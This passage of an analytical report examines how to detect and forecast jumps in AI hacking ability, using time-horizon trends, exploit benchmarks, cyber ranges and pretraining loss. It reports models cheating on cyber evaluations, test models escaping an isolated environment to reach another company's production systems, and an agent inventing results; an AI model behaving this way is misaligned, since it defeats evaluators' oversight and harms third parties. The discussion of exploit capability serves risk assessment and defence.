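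The choice of tasks affects the slope. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and corrected or removed faulty ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR re-tested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

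The choice of starting date matters even more. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024. A model can be far above a line fitted to six years of progress but close to one fitted to the last two, so whether it appears to break the trend can depend on the starting date.

METR extended the suite again in November 2026 and published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Hacking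 is more like the tasks where progress is fast, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't.

### Testing whether a new model is off the line

Even on a perfectly steady trend, individual models land above and below the line. The tester therefore needs a forecast interval, the range in which the next model should fall if nothing has changed. For a straight line fitted to *n* earlier models, the standard formula is

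$$\hat{y} \pm t_{n-2}\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(d_{\text{new}} - \bar{d})^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}}$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted horizon in doublings, *s* is the typical scatter of models around the line, *d̄* is the average release date, and *t* is a multiplier that gets larger when there are few models. The interval also widens as the new model's date gets further from the dates of the old ones.

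Suppose the scatter around the trend line is half a doubling and a new frontier model appears every two months. With eight earlier models, the 95% interval for the next one reaches about 1.6 doublings above the line, so the new model would need almost three times the predicted horizon to fall outside it. With only five earlier models, it would need almost five times. A test based on so few models can miss real jumps, and a result about one doubling above the line is very weak evidence of a break.

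The test can also produce false alarms. If the trend never changes and a tester checks twenty new models against a 95% interval, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will land above it by luck.

Kwa and colleagues had a case like this in their original data. The newest model, o3, was above the long-run trend, and the probability that chance alone would put it there was 0.006. They suggested that progress in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later supported this, dating a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. So o3 looked like an outlier but was part of a faster trend that had already begun.

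For hacking, the nearest thing to a formal test is Epoch AI's analysis, which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Neither interval includes zero, which is decent evidence that both models were ahead of the trend. But the interval for Mythos Preview is too wide to show whether its gain was modest or very large.

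*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on benchmark scales, raises the more basic objection that a benchmark may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. The same increase in score can therefore reflect a small or a very large increase in ability. Measuring a gain in months instead of points only partly solves this problem. Mythos Preview scored higher than every earlier model, so Epoch AI had to extend the trend line past its data to estimate when a model was due to reach that score. A different scale would bend the line and change the date.

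Time horizons use a familiar unit, but equal proportional gains can still reflect different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's software data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, a model could double its horizon there with little improvement.

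### AISI's estimate and the models that exceeded it

AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling applied to both the 50% and the 80% horizon. The February 2026 revision to 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon. It doesn't depend on one unusual model, since the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. METR's software data since late 2024 gave 4.2 months, also for the 80% horizon.

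Independent studies of AI hacking agree fairly well on the rate of improvement. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five public benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The study was rough because the models had only one attempt at each task, a limit Peters (2025) later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons*. A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, drew on ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

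| Study | Kind of task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | 6.8 months, 2019 to 2025 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Software | 50% | 4.3 months since 2023, 2.9 since 2024 |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

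They agree much less about the horizon itself. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a public hacking contest in March 2025 to estimate about an hour. Both horizons are for a 50% success rate. One difference is that Peters used estimated times for experts, while the contest figure uses the time of the median participant, who is slower. In METR's software data, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. A horizon from one study therefore can't be plotted on another study's trend line.

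Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 stood out clearly from AISI's own trend line. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

### How early was Mythos Preview?

The trend gives a rough idea of when a model should have managed tasks of that length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's setup. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 30 times as long, so the number of doublings needed is

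$$\log_2\left(\frac{480}{16}\right) \approx 4.9$$

That would take about 39 months at 8 months per doubling, until the end of 2028, or about 23 months at 4.7 months per doubling, until August 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI published its results on the six long tasks in May. Taken at face value, these results put the model more than a year ahead of even the faster trend.

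That overstates the lead, because the trend line runs through the best models of each period, and AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking. The line was therefore probably higher than 16 minutes in September 2025. If it was at 32 minutes, the faster trend would reach eight hours in about 18 months. If it was at an hour, the trend would take 14 months, and Mythos Preview would still have been early, but by eight months instead of sixteen.

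The eight-hour figure is also uncertain, even with a perfect score on six tasks. A model that could do only 80% of such tasks would have about a one in four chance of passing all six. At the usual 95% confidence, a perfect score on six tasks rules out only true success rates below about 61%. Repeating the same six doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is about how the model would do on different tasks. To rule out rates below 80%, AISI would need a perfect score on 14 long tasks.

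The calculation shows that results of this kind arrived much earlier than either trend implied. It doesn't establish a time horizon for Mythos Preview, and AISI's data aren't enough to estimate one precisely.

### What happens when a model passes everything

The logistic method estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which its success rate drops. If the model passes every long task, the data contain no such length. Raising *h* from 12 hours to 12 days then barely changes the curve's fit, so the estimate has a lower limit but almost no upper one. Researchers call such a test saturated.

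As a test suite saturates, the error bars on its estimates stretch upward. METR's enlarged suite gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

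Saturation can hide a jump as well as make its size hard to measure. In spring 2026, some commentators argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked equal. Some evaluators had tested the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were near their maximum score, so the stronger April version could not score much higher. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a gap between the April version and GPT-5.5.

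The highest achievable score on a benchmark may also be below 100%. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, were described too vaguely to be solved as intended. It therefore treated 95% as the ceiling, and suspected the true ceiling was lower. When scores level off near the ceiling, a tester who expects them to reach 100% may wrongly conclude that AI progress has slowed.

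Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make and even more expensive to time. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and AISI has only a few timings for its six. If the estimates for long tasks were all twice as high as they should be while those for short tasks were accurate, the newest models would be credited with one doubling too many. At AISI's rate, that would overstate their progress by 4.7 months.

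The error could also make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR would have to release more data for anyone to check this.

A model may pass a task without using the skill the task was meant to test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses software and then human reviewers to look for runs in which a model exploited the scoring, and rescores them where necessary. This is one reason METR takes at least one to two weeks to produce a horizon for a new model.

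### What the token cap hides

AISI chose its cap of 2.5 million tokens knowing that it would understate what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The cap keeps the test usable for comparing models, but the results only show what models can do within a tight token limit.

Until recently, a larger token budget hardly helped. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, notes that earlier models tended to lose track of what they were doing, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models make better use of them. In *More compute, more capability*, its main update on the subject since May, AISI measured the same horizons at several budgets. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus Research also gave GPT-5.3 Codex a second try, with a larger budget, at the tasks it had failed.

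| Who was tested | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model (AISI) | 80% | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| The current frontier (AISI) | 80% | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus Research) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |

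AISI's 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview passing every task of eight hours or more under the same cap. AISI gives the figure for "the current frontier" rather than a named model and calculated it with a modified version of the logistic fit, so it may not be comparable with the May results and shouldn't be used as an estimate of Mythos Preview's horizon.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so the cap affects long tasks most. A model that fails a long task may only have run out of tokens. A tester can check by raising the budget to see whether the score rises. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower limit on what the model can do.

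Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the token cap also distorts the trend. For models released over the year before the update, AISI's fitted line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. The rate of progress depends on how much an attacker can spend, so neither number is the true rate, but the first is roughly right for an attacker with little money and the second for a well-funded state.

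A cap might also exaggerate a jump. Suppose an older model could complete a ten-hour task with 5 million tokens and a newer one can do it with 2 million. Under AISI's cap the older model fails and the newer one succeeds, though the only difference is the number of tokens they need. The 10.5-hour result for GPT-5.3 Codex, which predates Mythos Preview, suggests that earlier models could already complete some long tasks if given enough tokens. It is unclear how much of the April gain under the cap came from models needing fewer tokens. To find out, testers would have to run the older models on the same tasks with much larger token budgets.

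### One break or a faster trend

AISI's data could not settle whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, because both models appeared in April 2026. Measuring how fast a trend is rising requires points at different dates, so these two could show only that the level had risen. The new level was also uncertain, because neither model's horizon had a firm upper limit.

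Results from later models can distinguish the two explanations, because under a faster trend each model would land further above the old trend line than the one before. If the doubling time had fallen from 4.7 months to 3, the two forecasts would differ by only 0.7 doublings after six months and about 1.4 after a year. Individual models can easily land half a doubling off the trend, so one more release wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation is right.

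The table shows how many frontier models are needed before the new slope differs from the old one by two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The count starts with the April models, and the assumed pace is one frontier model every two months.

| True new doubling time | Scatter of half a doubling | Scatter of a quarter of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 models, over 10 months | 4 models, over 6 months |
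| 2 months | 4 models, over 6 months | 3 models, over 4 months |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the old slope and the size of the scatter are known, and that the tester can measure each new model. On AISI's existing suite, models two and ten times as good as Mythos Preview would get the same perfect score on the long tasks. AISI said in May that it was building harder evaluations. By late October it had not published a new estimate of the doubling time on its blog, although developers had released several stronger models.

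The other evidence from 2026 is mixed. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were already above both of Lyptus Research's trend lines, which suggests that progress was speeding up before Mythos Preview. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar finding for general ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a range of benchmarks had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, though with considerable uncertainty and no clear cause.

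Mythos 5, however, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview when it came out in June. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks that was far from saturated, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. At the old rate, the horizon should lengthen by about a third in two months, so an isolated break would be followed by a modest gain like this one. But Mythos 5 is only one model from one company, and by the reasoning above, it would take at least one more model, and probably several, to distinguish a pause from a return to the old pace.

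## Checking a suspected jump against other evidence

AISI's time horizons showed that Mythos Preview arrived earlier than expected, but not how much earlier, because the model had passed all the longest tasks. Other evidence can help. A real jump should also appear on different tasks, including ones set and marked by people outside the company. If the jump matters in practice, it should eventually appear in attacks on real systems.

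### The same flaws, two models

A direct check is to give the old and new models the same task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic, using flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web code. Mozilla had already fixed all of them in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn the flaws into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to controlling the program 29 more times.

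Both models worked on the same flaws in the same test setup. The setup left out the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. These exploits alone would therefore not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Leaving out the sandbox helped both models, so it affects estimates of the danger more than estimates of the gap between them.

The gap is far too large to be luck. It is probably also too large to be steady progress that looks steep because an exploit takes many steps. Suppose each model had 300 attempts and an exploit takes ten equally hard steps. Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.7% then implies 61% per step, and Mythos Preview's 60% implies 95% per step. The failure rate per step fell from 39% to 5%, which is about three halvings. In the simple model of an attack as a chain of steps, each halving roughly doubles the time horizon,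 so this would be about 14 months of progress at AISI's faster rate, but the two models came out two months apart. Assuming five steps or twenty gives a similar answer. With 500 attempts each, the gain would be about two halvings, which is still much faster than AISI's rate.

Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and ranked the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest tiers and a handful in the next two, and took full control of ten fully patched programs. A tester who counted only crashes would have seen the total slightly more than double and missed the more striking change at the top of the scale, although Mythos Preview reached that tier in only about one in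 700 runs.

A suspected jump may also reflect memory, since a model may have read about an old flaw during training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Testing models on previously unknown flaws avoids this problem, which is one reason Anthropic turned to them. In about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, the model found the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other problems. This is good evidence of what Mythos Preview can do but weak evidence of a jump. Testing for a jump would require repeating the search with Opus 4.6 on the same budget.

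### Benchmarks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic designed those tests and sells the model, so results on benchmarks designed by others are stronger evidence. Two such benchmarks appeared within weeks of the announcement. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is the set of 41 Chrome flaws described earlier. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, has 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Cheng and colleagues report results on both.

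| Test | What stayed the same | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | Flaws and test setup | 2 working exploits | 181 working exploits |
| ExploitBench | Flaws, scaffold and number of turns | 0 of 41 flaws fully exploited | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Flaws, prompts, scaffold and two-hour limit | 15 of 898 flaws exploited | 157 of 898 |

Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Government testers later got a figure similar to Anthropic's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an average of 20 full exploits out of 41 for the most capable models, with their safeguards switched off.

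On ExploitGym, a model sometimes broke in through a flaw other than the one it was supposed to use. Counting those cases raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36. Leaving them out gives a better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, but an attacker would care about the total that includes them.

One test left it unclear whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Cheng and colleagues had the models attack copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the amount taken by Anthropic's models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, and at that rate a 75% gain is less than three weeks of progress. However, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so it had no room to score higher. With so few contracts, one or two valuable ones can also decide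 the total.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw and end when the model controls one program. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can move through a network. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and tries to gain full control within 100 million tokens. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes.

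| Model | Results published | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 |

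The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The early checkpoint had never got past that range's office computers. Riegler and colleagues cite an earlier AISI result in which GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, slightly below the figure in the table.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If two equally good models complete the range nine times between them in twenty attempts, the chance that a given one leads by at least 6 to 3 is about 18%. The results therefore do not establish that the later Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The difference between Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts and Opus 4.6's none is much harder to explain by chance.

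The jump looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, in a simulated attack on a company, the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months before. At that rate, the average on "The Last Ones" would have risen from 16 to between 19 and 20 in the two months after Opus 4.6. The early Mythos Preview reached 22. The comparison is rough, because the steps differ in difficulty and the average can't rise above 32, but it suggests that the early checkpoint was somewhat ahead of the earlier pace and had just become reliable enough to finish.

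By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range "The Last Ones". The best averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps, so the next model can gain at most 3.5, and the range will soon be of little use for detecting another jump. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, but its blog listed no results from such a range by late October.

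### Gains between checkpoints

Epoch AI points out that AISI first tested the early checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners received the stronger version. AISI's first published results therefore understated the ability of a model that companies were already using.

Testing a model only at release gives little warning, and a single result can't show whether the ability grew steadily during training or appeared near the end. Testing an early checkpoint gives more warning, but the finished model may be considerably better. A developer that tests several checkpoints gets early warning and can see how fast the ability is rising. Testers should also name the checkpoint they used, since two evaluations of "Mythos Preview" could cover versions with quite different skills.

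Testing more often produces more false alarms if each test is small. A developer that runs a cyber range ten times on every checkpoint will sometimes see the number of completions double by chance. More attempts would help, as would recording the average number of steps completed, which varies less than the number of full completions. AISI notes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do, so a released model needs another test after substantial further training, even if its name stays the same.

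### Did the model improve, or the scaffold?

Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test combined, and that evaluators often credit the model with work that other components did. Their small pipeline is an extreme case. It found all nine planted flaws with its hand-made parts and confirmed none without them. Pattern matching and hand-written test inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and the one find credited to the language model duplicated a find by another component.

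The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score means little by itself, because they had revised the pipeline against these same nine flaws over five versions. One early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the program's code. The difference between the two configurations is the useful evidence, since the model and the target were the same in both.

Riegler and colleagues cite a more impressive example from other researchers. A system called AgentFlow automatically searched for better scaffolds around an open-weight model and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search took a lot of computing power, occupying 192 specialised processors for a week, but it did not need a restricted model.

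They also point out that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. They argue that similar skills had already spread, so restricting one model gained less time than policymakers supposed. The scores are best read as a tie, since AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier, which would reverse the order. All these figures also come from the early checkpoint. More importantly, a tie between two companies' models is evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model with these skills, but not that a scaffold produced the gain.

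The best way to answer the scaffold argument is to test different models with the same scaffold. ExploitBench does this and gives every model 300 turns. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model fully exploited any. One other model on the scoreboard fully exploited two, but with a proprietary scaffold. On this test, the proprietary scaffold therefore added two full exploits for that model, compared with the 21 added by switching to Mythos Preview.

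A fixed scaffold might happen to suit one model. ExploitGym instead ran each model in the scaffold its developer recommends, and Mythos Preview still had more than ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6, which used the same Claude scaffold. Anthropic's own search for new flaws used a simple scaffold that ran the target program in isolation, with a prompt of about a paragraph instructing the model to find a vulnerability.

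None of this contradicts Riegler and colleagues' experiment, which did not vary the size of the model. They explicitly make no claim that systems matter more than models, but they do show that a model's test score can underestimate what a skilled team could do with it. Some of the attacks that Mythos Preview made easy may already have been possible for a team with an older model and months to build a scaffold. The jump was largest for people without such a team. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

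### Open-weight models

If hacking skill comes with general progress, other developers should see similar rises. An early indication came from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. ExploitBench awards partial credit, however, and Kimi K3 did not produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests.

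On "The Last Ones", the same model averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack once. A model can therefore take over a weakly defended network without being able to write the most difficult exploits. The range was designed with a path through it, which a model can follow if it is persistent and keeps track of what it has learned. A jump in results on ranges therefore does not imply a jump on exploit benchmarks, or vice versa.

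Kimi K3 got about as far in July as Opus 4.6 had in February. That five-month gap is within the four to seven months AISI measured for other open models. AISI cautioned that the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat April's larger jumps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights. Anyone can therefore now run Kimi K3 without the company's supervision.

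Results from the next Kimi model suggest that open models could repeat those jumps. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covers the October release. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on one hacking test, and the new model scored 90.5%. After Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, the score fell to 81%, reversing only about a sixth of the gain.

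Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, across hundreds of kinds of work. A large rise in hacking skill therefore did not require a new base model. Anyone who watched only for new base models or unusually large initial training runs would have missed the rise.

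Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as an advance in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Removing cyberattack material also had only a small effect. Both points support the idea that much of the hacking skill came from general training. But the scores are Moonshot's own, and Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check them before it published the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability before publication, after which a developer can no longer be sure that a change will reach every copy.

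Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had a similar surprise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company added training data and practice tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model got better at finding flaws, as intended, but its skill at exploiting them rose more than Z.ai wanted, and its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Since Z.ai had trained for a closely related skill, the gain in exploitation was not purely a by-product of better programming, but training to find flaws evidently also helped the model exploit them.

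These cases make it harder to dismiss the reported jump with Mythos Preview as one company's publicity. Other developers, including one with reason to play down its model's hacking ability, also reported steep rises in exploit skill.

### Recorded flaws and real attacks

If a new model is much better at finding flaws, public records should show more of them. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with heavy new spending. Project Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Running ten times as many searches with an older model might also have found many more flaws.

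Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, and all 112 bugs that they reported to Mozilla using that model were real. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had used several AI tools before they got results from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

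Curl is an unusually hard test, because other tools had already removed the easier bugs. Mozilla, by contrast, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. These save maintainers a lot of work, but they are a smaller gain than a leap in the ability to find flaws would be.

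Recorded flaws can rise without a rise in attacks, because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it before anyone exploits it. But if attackers always exploited the same share of recorded flaws, twice as many recorded flaws would mean twice as many exploited ones. Epoch AI counted only the flaws, so its figures can't show whether attacks rose too.

Woodward and Rogoyski, two security researchers at the University of Surrey, doubt that AI has changed what a well-run organisation needs to do. They say that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical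 work against about thirty organisations. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some results, so people had to check its work. The National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

But these observations come from models older than Mythos Preview, and Woodward and Rogoyski also describe a more recent case that fits their view less well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found and used a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably blame OpenAI's poor containment rather than any intention in the models, but finding and using an unknown vulnerability is still more advanced than exploiting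 default passwords.

There is less disagreement about the remedies. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates regularly, controlling access, configuring systems properly and keeping logs. But defenders must now do some of this faster. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known Linux flaw and a reference to the relevant code change. It produced a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, where a skilled researcher would typically have needed days or weeks. Regular updates still protect against such an attack, but monthly updates may come too late.

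### Which claims of a jump hold up

The claim about exploit development has the best support. The gap remains when the flaws and the scaffold are the same. Outside researchers verified it, and government testers later measured a similar level. A rise that large in two months is hard to explain as ordinary progress.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulated company network. The claim of a jump holds for small, weakly defended networks, though the average number of steps completed rose much less sharply than the number of full attacks. Nobody has yet shown a comparable jump against a network with active defenders. Running both Opus 4.6 and the newest models against such a network would be a good test.

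The evidence supports the claim that new models are very good at finding flaws, but not that this ability rose suddenly, because spending rose at the same time. Giving old and new models the same budget to search for flaws could settle fairly cheaply whether there was a sudden gain.

Mythos Preview was unmatched in exploit development for a short time at most. GPT-5.5 completed the same range within weeks, and by July the government testers described several models as performing at about Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench. A government that had prepared for one dangerous model in April would have faced several by the summer.

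## Forecasting a jump before release

Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview by the time outside testers had measured the rise in exploit skill. To give defenders more time, someone has to forecast such a rise before or during the model's training. Several methods exist, but those that give the earliest results are the least closely tied to hacking.

### Computing power and pretraining loss

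Before a training run begins, the developer knows how large it will be, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. But the same amount of computation achieves more each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, matching 2025 results with 2019 data and methods would take about 44 times as much computation. The models were small and the test questions fairly easy, so the figures for frontier models may differ. Still, anyone who watches only for unusually large runs could miss a jump that comes from better data.

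Pretraining loss captures those improvements, because it depends on what the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is its average surprise on *N* tokens of text that it has not seen before:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the loss in another form, *e*ᴸ. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

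For models built in the same way, loss falls along a smooth curve as computation *C* increases:

$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h$$

A developer can estimate the constants *c*, *γ* and *h* from small training runs and then predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it.

Outsiders rarely saw developers' loss figures until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure, and acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

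In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A model starting from 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in roughly three years at the old one.

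Which rate to use depends on why it changed. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem and then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep fall should end when the backlog of research runs out, but it should continue if research itself has become faster. A few more models would help to distinguish the two explanations.

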